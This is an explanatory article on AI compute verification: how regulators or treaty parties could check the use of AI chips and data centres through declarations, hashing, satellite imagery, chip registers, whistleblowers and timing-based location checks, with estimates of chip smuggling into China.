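# AI compute verification: what can be checked about how others use AI chips and data centres

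## What is being verified, and why through computing power

AI compute verification is the study of how one party can check what an untrusted party does with its AI chips and data centres. The operator, called the "prover" in many papers, runs the chips. The verifier wants to know whether the operator keeps to agreed rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists regulators, treaty bodies and auditors as verifiers.

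Many of the rules to be verified are still hypothetical. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research institute RAND, lists a range of them, from publishing how much computation went into each advanced model to halting work on a model while its risks are unmanageable. The rules differ widely, but they leave the verifier with much the same practical problem of finding out what models, data and code the operator really used.

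### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of the computation a neural network needs. Nvidia sells the best-known ones, under the older name of graphics processing units (GPUs). Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same job. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is now used as a unit for measuring computing power. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and gives the result in H100-equivalents. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

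AI chips are installed in servers: Nvidia's DGX H100 server holds eight, and its newer GB200 NVL72 joins 72 in a single rack. Fast cables connect many servers into a cluster, so that thousands of chips can work on one job. A data centre houses one or more clusters along with their power supply and cooling. The largest that Epoch AI knew of in late November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with the computing power of about 1.475 million H100s and 1,246 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. Both figures are outside estimates, which should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

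### One training step, and inference

A neural network is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure for using them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights, and inference runs the finished model to produce outputs. A workload is any computing job run on the chips, including training, inference and anything else.

Training a language model means repeating one step many times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the network, which predicts each next word, and the software measures the error in those predictions as a single number, the loss. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the network to calculate how much the loss would change for a slight increase in each weight separately. The list of these rates of change, one per weight, is the gradient.

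When each chip has processed only its own share of the batch, as is common, the chips must then exchange their gradients and average them. With *N* chips, the average is *g* = (*g*₁ + … + *g*ₙ)/*N*. The parameter update then changes every weight slightly to reduce the loss. In its simplest form, it replaces the weights *w* with *w* − *ηg*, where *η* is a small step size. The process repeats with the next batch. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes large runs as thousands or millions of such updates over weeks or months. The weights of a large model do not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split them into shards and place one shard on each chip, which adds more traffic between chips.

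Inference needs only the forward pass. It has no gradients to exchange or weights to update, so it requires far less communication between chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the weight update is the most distinctive sign of training in a chip's electrical current. They expect memory, not arithmetic, to limit the speed of the update, so the chip briefly draws less current.

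An inspector cannot tell from the hardware alone whether chips are being used for training or inference, because the same chips can do both. Semafor reported that Anthropic ran its Claude model on a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips across three US states, mostly for inference, and that some of them switched to training in the evening and back to inference when customers returned the next day.

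### Why chips rather than code or data

Baker and colleagues choose to verify chips because they are bulky enough to find and specialised enough that counting them intrudes on little else. Code and data are harder to track because they fit on a disk and anyone can copy them without leaving a trace. Electricity is a poor target because nearly everything uses it. But the harm a model can do depends on its code, training data and weights, and Shavit concedes that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, with differences at most in the code and data.

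The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, gives five reasons for verifying AI through computing power. Advanced AI requires it, large amounts of it are hard to conceal, governments can withhold it, engineers can measure it, and few firms make it. The last reason may be the most important. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a single firm, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines that such chips require, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. Ownership is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

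A limit on the computation used in training can be expressed as a number of chips running for a given time. A US executive order of 2023, which the White House withdrew in 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ a day, so reaching the threshold would take about 1.16 million chip-days, or 12,900 H100s running at full speed for 90 days. Real chips never run at full speed, so a real training run would need more chips or more time. In theory, Colossus 2 could reach the threshold in about nineteen hours.

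*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that chips are also a better thing to track than the data centres that house them. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, and a secret data centre may be hard to find, whereas the supply chain for chips is narrow enough to monitor from the start.

The case for verifying AI through computing power has weaknesses. When chips are rented, it is harder to tell who is responsible for their use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic do not own the vast majority of the chips they use. A register of owners would therefore mostly list the companies they rent from. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in circulation when Shavit wrote, many without the security features his design needs. Once trained, a model can run on consumer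 hardware that no treaty is going to police. As algorithms improve, a given ability takes fewer chips each year. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit will hold forever. For them, the purpose of verification is to monitor frontier AI, so that the world understands the newest abilities and prepares defences before everyone has them.

### Who would use such checks

Export-control agencies want to know what happens to a chip after it is sold. Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that the United States was restricting sales of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, which blocked harmless uses as well as the military uses it wanted to prevent. If sellers could check how buyers use the chips, they would have an alternative to refusing sales to a whole country.

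A domestic regulator has an easier job because it can legally demand records, send inspectors, and fine or prosecute a company that lies. The 2023 reporting rule relied on this kind of legal authority, but a reporting rule alone does not enable the regulator to detect a company that fails to report.

Verification is hardest between rival states, and much of the literature designs for that case. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their report as an answer to how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement on AI. Neither will hold back if it suspects that the other is racing ahead in secret. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each has reason to defect. They argue that better means of checking can make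 new agreements possible, as happened with missiles before the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. A state is also far more capable of cheating than a company, because it can order several firms to contribute chips to a hidden project and assign its best hackers to defeat the checks.

### The four questions

Baker and colleagues adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, into four things that a verifier must establish. All four depend on the operator declaring which large clusters it owns and what it did with them, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. A job the operator has reported is a declared workload, and any other job is undeclared.

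An operator might declare that it has one data centre with 20,000 chips, and that for three months 12,000 of them trained a model while 8,000 served customers.

- Is the declared work what the operator claims it to be? The 12,000 chips may have trained a different model, or the same model on different data.
- Does the declared work meet the rules? The report may be perfectly honest and the model may still lack a required safety test. Some operators will declare a breach openly and hope that nobody reads the file closely.
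- Does the declared work account for the whole of the known data centre? Customers may have kept only 5,000 of the 8,000 chips busy, which leaves 3,000 for something else.
- Are there other data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that the operator never mentioned?

If the answers to all four questions are satisfactory, no large-scale violation can be taking place. "Large-scale" here means using thousands of high-end chips for several months, and Baker and colleagues do not promise to detect anything smaller.

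The decomposition is most useful for finding the weak spot in a proposal, because a cheater will pick the easiest way through. A scheme with a 95% chance of catching false declarations but a 10% chance of finding a hidden site therefore has roughly a 10% chance of catching a cheater. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the weak spot to be the search for hidden sites, which gets harder as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. Baker and colleagues note that an operator could also avoid detection by combining a little unreported work in a known data centre with a small hidden one, each too minor to count alone. They propose setting the threshold for each question lower than the threshold for the whole, for example at half.

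### A cheater who must not be caught

How good a check has to be depends on whom it is meant to stop. Shavit borrows from cryptography the idea of a covert adversary, here an operator that would gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can go on looking innocent. To deter such an operator, the verifier only has to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile, not impossible.

Write *p* for the chance of detection, *C* for the cost of being caught and *G* for the gain from cheating. The bet is bad when

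*p* × *C* > *G*.

Say a secret training run is worth $1 billion to a company, and discovery would cost it $5 billion in fines, lost contracts and lost chip supplies. Any chance of detection above 20% deters it. If discovery costs only $1.25 billion, the chance has to exceed 80%. And if discovery costs less than the gain, no check deters at all, however good. (This version lets the cheater keep the gain after being caught. If discovery wipes out the gain as well, the condition softens to *p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *G*.)

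By this formula, even modest checks can be useful, especially when repeated. A monthly check that catches a violation one time in ten has a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of catching it at least once in a year. This assumes the misses are independent, but often they will not be, because a disguise that gets past a sensor one month will probably get past it the next.

Deterrence is harder with states. A government that believes a secret model would bring lasting military superiority may value the gain from cheating, *G*, so highly that no sanction matches it. A government that no longer minds being seen to cheat is no longer a covert adversary. Plain refusal to be verified is a simpler case, which Shavit would treat as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do.

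False alarms also weaken deterrence. The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted activity that a check wrongly flags. At a rate of 1%, an honest operator with 10,000 jobs faces 100 accusations, which are too unreliable to justify a $5 billion penalty. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier respond to unclear findings in steps, from a request for clarification to a temporary shutdown of the cluster or a partial penalty.

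### Hashes and commitments

An operator will not simply hand over its records, least of all to a rival state, because its weights and training data may be worth billions. Much of the field therefore relies on a technique that fixes the contents of a record now and leaves disclosure for later.

A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short fingerprint of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 turns the text "hello world" into a string of 64 characters that begins b94d27b9. For "Hello World", the string begins a591a6d4. Any change to the file, however small, produces an unrelated fingerprint. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 so that nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the file, or find a second file with the same fingerprint.

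An operator can use a hash to commit to a log entry. For example, on 3 March the operator writes in its log, "12,000 chips trained model A; 8,000 served customers," and sends the verifier only the hash of that line. In June the verifier asks for the entry and hashes what the operator provides. If the two hashes match, the operator has not altered the entry since March.

A line this short is easy to guess. A verifier could hash "11,999 chips", "12,000 chips" and so on until one matched, so the operator adds a long random string to the line before hashing it and keeps that string secret until June. Even then, the operator can send the record to an auditing environment instead of showing it to the verifier. This is a sealed computer system that examines the record and releases only an agreed answer such as "pass" or "fail".

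A commitment stops the operator from changing its account later, but that account may have been false from the start. Taking the hash from something the operator does not control avoids this problem. In Shavit's design, software built into the chip hashes the weights in its memory at random moments, because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in innocuous weights just beforehand. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing the data that passes along the cables in and out of a data centre.

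Once the records are fixed, the verifier can check a random sample. If a fraction *q* of the records is false and the verifier picks *k* of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreports one record in a thousand. The size of the data centre does not affect this probability, so the same 3,200 challenges are enough for a million records or a trillion. The calculation holds only if an examiner can tell when a sampled record is false.

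### Where the field came from

Shavit's 2023 paper combined these pieces into one design. Chips would log hashed snapshots of the weights they held, and operators would keep records that let inspectors trace each snapshot to the training run that produced it. Governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up an uncounted stock.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors this would take. Catching any run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days, with 90% probability, anywhere in the world, would require some 232,000 chip inspections a year. At a thousand chips per inspector, that means about 232 people, slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumed a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That equals 30 million H100s, still more than the roughly 20 million given in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't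 use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so the assumption is not yet out of date. The estimate also assumed that every chip carries the logging software, which Shavit acknowledged, and he presented the design as a list of unsolved problems.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed methods for locating chips, confirming that known chips are not being used in a large training run, and confirming that safety tests were run on the right model. They judged that the vast majority of these methods needed years of development, but that on-site inspectors could often make up for the missing technology.

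Two longer reports followed in July 2025. Baker and colleagues supplied the four questions and proposed six largely independent layers of checks for answering them. Harack and colleagues, a group centred on Oxford, made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. They still concluded that states could verify rules on data-centre computation after about five years of serious effort, though not with what existed at the time. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reported a wide range of expert estimates for checks built into hardware for use between states, from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility.

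In 2026 researchers began measuring what a chip's power draw reveals about its work. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded it during training, inference and unrelated work, then tried to disguise the training. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied the problem from the cheater's side, using Nvidia's older A100 chips, and found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation. A month later, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) got better results by first recording what the operator's declared work looks like and then watching for departures from it. These experiments tested individual chips, while the clusters that a treaty would cover contain hundreds of thousands.

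## Searching for undeclared data centres

A check installed at a declared data centre cannot detect chips kept elsewhere. The operator in the earlier example declared 20,000 chips. A verifier could meter those chips, sample their records and rerun their work for a year without finding a fault, while the operator trained a forbidden model on 20,000 others it had never declared. Stricter checks at declared sites make this more likely, because they leave a hidden site as the easiest way to cheat. They also make cheating more expensive, since the operator has to buy and house a second set of chips. But unless the verifier has a fair chance of finding that second set, a clean record at the declared sites is weak evidence that the operator is complying.

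The difficulty of the search depends on how small a site can be and still matter, and a few thousand chips are enough. Nvidia rates an eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, and Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide to how the group estimates the size of data centres, adds 14% for other computing equipment. That makes about 1.45 kilowatts per chip, so 5,000 chips need only about 7 megawatts. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so at Colossus 2's efficiency, 7 megawatts would support the equivalent of more than 8,000 H100s.

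### Satellite and thermal images

Epoch AI's analysts tell an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby. Analysts can see these features in commercial satellite images with a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel or finer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

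Satellite and aerial images work best for checking claims about a site whose location is already known. On 21 April 2025 Khazna, a builder of data centres in the United Arab Emirates, reported that the steel structures of its planned 100-megawatt site in Ajman were complete. A satellite image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only in August. In Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site. Photographs from an aeroplane showed 35, and the company began removing the extra ones after public complaints.

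Finding a site from scratch is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite imagery poorly suited to this because even very large data halls can look too generic to recognise, and its study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. A 50-megawatt site could hold about 34,000 H100s. Running at about half their theoretical speed, as is common in training, these chips would perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the old US reporting rule, in about ten weeks. So a site near the lower limit of what analysts can recognise could be large enough for a serious violation.

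Epoch AI learns of most sites in its data centre catalogue from company announcements, news reports and social media, then uses satellite images to fill in the details. After reading about Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts scanned images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to a known Amazon site in Indiana. On 3 December 2026 the catalogue covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%), even though the companies involved mostly do not mind being found. Part of the shortfall is deliberate, since the group mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. But Epoch AI also acknowledges that the many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount, and that Amazon's standard building, which has no obvious fans outside, can house tens of thousands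 of Trainium chips.

A systematic search of a whole country is possible in principle. Commercial satellite images start at roughly $15 per square kilometre, so covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost at least $144 million. Governments with their own satellites could avoid this cost, but would still have to interpret the images. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect machine learning to help considerably. The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful, because a detector would need many training images and data centres are hard to distinguish systematically from other industrial buildings.

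A data centre's heat is harder to hide than its building, because nearly all the electricity its chips use turns into heat that the site has to get rid of. Wasil and colleagues therefore think infrared imaging is particularly promising for finding concealed sites, but there is still little evidence for this. The Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal imaging to future research, though it notes that HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, offers thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. That should be enough to distinguish neighbouring buildings, but it isn't known how small a data centre the satellite could detect, and many factories also give off heat. An operator could also hide the heat by building underground or pumping it into a large body of water.

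Baker and colleagues class satellite images as only a supplement for this reason, but they point out that evasion creates its own risks. An operator that wants to put its data centre under water may have to hire one of the few companies that have built one before, and someone at that company may reveal the project.

### From cooling towers to chips

Once analysts have found a site, they can use its cooling equipment to estimate roughly how many chips are inside. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) does this for a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest AI data centres in China.

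The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The North zone's buildings have far fewer cooling towers than the rest, so Cottier and Bye judged them unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and excluded them. That left four apparently complete buildings.

The next step goes from cooling to electricity. Epoch AI's model estimates how much heat a cooling unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area, using the specifications of hundreds of products. Then

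IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The model's estimates have been close where analysts could check them. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, it estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, and a permit states a capacity equivalent to about 212 megawatts. For the four Horinger buildings, it estimated 286 megawatts of IT power.

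Only three of the four buildings appeared to be running. The evidence was the coloured ghosts that spinning fans leave in satellite images, apparent water vapour above a cooling tower, and cars parked outside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in the catalogue, also assumes that chips fill only about 76% of the rack space, the rate reported for the surrounding district. This lowers the estimate for the four buildings to 216 megawatts, of which the three in operation account for 170.

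Satellite images cannot show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the models from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. That is about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power used by other equipment. They rate a 910C at 0.76 of an H100, so the 910Cs are equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, and the 910Bs bring the total to 81,000.

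The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the upper end is nearly four times the lower. Part of this uncertainty comes from the cooling model. A unit's real capacity can in theory be double or half the prediction, though Epoch AI's power estimates should usually fall within the factor of 1.4 mentioned earlier. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The choice of chip matters at least as much. If the 170 megawatts at Horinger were feeding chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, the site would have the computing power of about 200,000 H100s.

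Cottier and Bye checked their result against Huawei's sales. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have taken about 11% of them, which is plausible for a flagship site.

A secret site would be much harder to size. The Horinger estimate drew on Huawei's own documentation, a local government notice about one of the buildings, the district's occupancy rate and public evidence about chip sales. It also excluded the North zone on the assumption that a building without much visible cooling has no AI chips in it, and a cheater could exploit that assumption.

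### Electricity, permits and customs records

Electricity use can also help reveal a data centre. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a verifier could get grid data through espionage or its own measuring devices, then estimate a site's computation from the energy reaching it. They compare this to economists who doubted China's reported growth because its energy consumption did not match. The method suits very large sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much electricity as around a million American homes. By the same ratio, a 7-megawatt site uses as much as about 7,000 homes and could easily pass for a factory. Wasil and colleagues accept that coarse measurements may catch only large violations, and that putting a data centre inside a power plant would be a simple way around the method.

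Permits can reveal smaller sites where the law requires them. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application often lists the number and capacity of the generators, and sometimes the owner and the building plans. Generator capacity is an imperfect guide to a site's power use, because some of the largest AI sites now have much less backup power than they use at their peak. Epoch AI had six sources on the power capacity of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. Permit searches also depend on local governments publishing their files, which a state hiding a data centre will not do, so Baker and colleagues would also look at the records of companies that supply data-centre components.

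Customs records can help find undeclared data centres regardless of building size. Wasil and colleagues would look for a surge in imports of AI chips to a region, well beyond what the declared data centres there need. But 5,000 chips fit in 625 servers, or a few lorry-loads, and a shipment that small stands out only where imports are normally low. The records also miss smuggled chips, chips made in the country, and older chips that were already there.

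Banks could report large purchases of AI hardware as they already report suspected money laundering. Epoch AI puts the cost of a data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so a 7-megawatt site would cost roughly $270 million. A bank might well notice a payment of that size from an obscure company, but it might miss the purchase if a government split it among shell companies.

### Counting chips from the factory

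A verifier can also try to account for all AI chips, starting at the few factories that make them. In the simplest version, it takes the number produced, subtracts those destroyed and those installed at known sites, and treats the remainder as missing.

A small percentage error in an estimate of the world's AI chips can leave many of them unaccounted for. The world's stock is roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, so a 1% error is 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days at half their peak speed. Current estimates are far less precise than that. If Epoch AI's catalogue covers 46% of the total, nearly 11 million H100-equivalents are outside it, presumably almost all in ordinary data centres that nobody has tried to hide. Manufacturers' records would narrow the gap considerably if the manufacturers were willing to share them and the verifier trusted them.

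If a chip manufacturer does not cooperate, others can still estimate the most chips it could make from its supply of parts. Epoch AI expects high-bandwidth memory to be the main constraint on Huawei's chip output until about 2028, so the memory available to Huawei can be used to estimate its maximum output. Such an estimate does not show where the chips are, and it becomes less reliable as China makes more of this memory itself, because domestic production does not pass through customs.

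Baker and colleagues prefer to track individual chips. In their chain-of-custody proposal, the verifier picks random chips from a register and confirms the location and owner of each, from manufacture until destruction, using inspections, cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake. Owners of small quantities could be exempt. The sampling formula from the previous section shows why this can work where totals fail. Suppose the register lists 20 million chips and an operator has moved 10,000 of them, one in 2,000, to a hidden site. A random sample of 6,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing chips, which the operator would then have to account for. Dividing the hidden chips among many small buildings would defeat satellite detection but would not change this probability.

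However, the sample can only include registered chips. Manufacturers sold millions of chips before any register existed, and owners can keep some of these secret by not reporting them. Baker and colleagues think verifiers could perhaps trace many of the chips sold earlier, but they acknowledge that this existing stock is a problem for the method.

As the world's AI computing capacity grows, chips sold before a register began will make up a smaller share of it. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued, the older chips would make up 30% of the total after one year and 9% after two. Their share may fall more slowly, because the capacity sold each quarter has grown by only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling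 every 9 months*. The older chips would also keep working as their share fell. If 1% of today's stock stayed off the register, that would still be 200,000 H100-equivalents in two years, less any that had broken down. An agreement that limited chip production would keep the unregistered chips a large share of the total for longer.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Baker and colleagues put more weight on people than on satellites. Three of their six main layers of verification are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work, and each could in principle expose a hidden site without the other two. They argue that large projects need many people, any of whom may talk. A secret data centre involves AI engineers, the officials who ordered it, builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers and accountants. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner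 Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) cites a local report that nearly 30,000 construction workers were on site for 22 data-centre projects in one industrial zone, an average of almost 1,400 per project. Large teams also build the models. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models.

A technician at a secret data centre may not know that it is secret, and so may not realise there is anything to report. Baker and colleagues would therefore let employees see the parts of their employer's declarations that concern their own work, on a computer that both sides supervise. Because a state could monitor or block messages, they also propose that relevant employees regularly visit an office that the verifier controls. Every visit would last the same time, so that nobody outside could tell who had reported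 something.

Financial rewards may encourage people to report undeclared data centres. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Wasil and colleagues cite a case against the bank Merrill Lynch in which three people received $83 million. Large rewards also tempt people to invent violations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the report.

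Interviews are meant for employees who would not willingly reveal an undeclared data centre. Employees who have agreed on a false story may contradict each other under questioning. More reliable lie detectors would make interviews more effective, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can search for undeclared data centres without the operator's permission. In nuclear verification, a similar field, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. Countries with weak agencies would have to rely on countries with strong ones, which is awkward when the accuser is a rival of the accused and its agency will not reveal its sources.

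The value of all three methods depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. This is the main objection to the methods, and Baker and colleagues raise it themselves. The sampling formula can be used to estimate the effect, with *n* as the number of insiders instead of sampled records and *r* as each insider's independent chance of exposing the project. With 500 insiders and a 0.5% chance each, exposure is 92% likely. That falls to 22% if there are only 50 insiders, or if there are 500 but each is ten times less likely to talk. Nobody knows the real value of *r* for a secret AI project, and the insiders' chances would not be independent, because a state would vet and watch them all. It would also tell most of the builders nothing about what the building was for. Automation may also reduce *n* as AI systems take over more of the engineering, although somebody still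 has to build and maintain the site.

Even a truthful report is seldom enough to prove that an undeclared data centre exists. Like a suspicious satellite image, it gives the verifier a location to inspect, and inspectors must then be allowed in before the operator can empty the building.

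## Checking where chips are and who uses them

Confirming the locations of 6,000 chips picked at random from a register is slow if an inspector has to visit each one. For most of them, a verifier could instead send the chip a message over the internet and time the reply.

### Timing a reply

The verifier sets up a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known location. The landmark sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signature. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the exchange took. Because the number is new every time, the operator cannot prepare the reply in advance.

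Signals have a maximum speed, so the time puts a cap on the distance. If the round trip takes a time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip can be no further away than

*d* = *v* · *t* / 2.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If a chip replies within 1 millisecond of a request, it is at most 100 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Suppose an owner registers a chip in Singapore, where there is also a landmark, and a smuggler moves it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. Its reply would then take at least 26 milliseconds. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a cautious verifier would allow 150 km per millisecond instead of 100. The reply from Shenzhen would still take at least 17 milliseconds.

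An operator can add delay to a chip's reply but cannot remove it, so the chip can be made to look farther away than it is but never closer. The verifier should therefore require proof that each chip is near its registered address, rather than try to detect chips in forbidden places. With several landmarks, each reply time limits the chip to a circle around one landmark, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that tampering with the delays tends to produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations.

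Real networks make the cap much looser than in the formula. Cables rarely run in straight lines, routers hold data in queues, the message has to pass through other parts of the server before it reaches the AI chip, and signing takes time. If these delays add 5 milliseconds, the cap grows by 500 km. The verifier can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply, which removes most of the queueing delay. It can also subtract the usual signing time, but if it subtracts too much, a chip that signs unusually fast will appear closer than it is.

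A design document also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which draws on interviews with academic specialists, proposes dealing with some of this by first calibrating the landmarks against each other and placing more of them near sensitive borders. That is fairly easy in countries that want to buy American chips. But under a treaty between rivals, the verifier would need landmarks on the other side's territory and would have to be sure that nobody had moved or altered them.

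Timing-based checks can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not to reliably tell Singapore from Johor, the Malaysian data-centre hub across the strait, or one data centre from its neighbour. Satellite positioning is far more precise, but a GPS receiver will generally accept a false signal from a nearby transmitter. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on the method from the US think tank IAPS, favours timing because it is harder to fake and still precise enough to enforce export controls.

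### The signing key and the inspector

The timing shows where the key is, which is useful only if the key is still in the chip. A smuggler who copied it out could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to sign the messages while the chip worked in Shenzhen, and every reply would arrive on time. (A computer in Singapore that merely forwarded the messages to Shenzhen would not help, because the forwarding would add the 26 milliseconds.)

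Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its key. They propose recognising each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and their prototype identified chips it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy. But the tests were small, and a register of millions of chips would contain many more similar fingerprints.

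The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that checks running purely in software are easier to fool than ones built into tamper-proof hardware, but argues that a large smuggled data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips, which would be expensive. The cost would rise with every chip if attackers had to open each one in a laboratory, but if a software flaw exposed the chips' cryptographic keys, faking the location of each additional chip would cost almost nothing.

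An on-site inspector can check whether the chip is there, whether anyone has opened it, and whether its serial number matches the register, none of which delay checks can show. Visits are also the only option for data centres that their owners keep off the internet for security. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar starts with delay checks and follows up anomalies with a video or on-site inspection. A slow or missing reply may only mean a broken cable, so it makes sense to treat it as a reason to inspect, not as proof of wrongdoing.

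### Smuggling and the CSET study

Most work on location checks aims to help the United States find out which advanced AI chips reach China despite the export restrictions it has imposed since 2022. This aim is narrower than verifying a treaty, but smuggled chips matter for verification generally because they add to the stock of unregistered chips.

Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled. US indictments and press investigations have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes. The chips in these schemes set a minimum, and researchers have to guess what share of the total they represent. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview about the CSET study, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates the smuggled computing power instead, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about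 3% of the world's total. Working together at half their peak speed, these chips would perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the old reporting rule, in three and a half days. At the upper end of Epoch AI's range, most of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 would have been smuggled in. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

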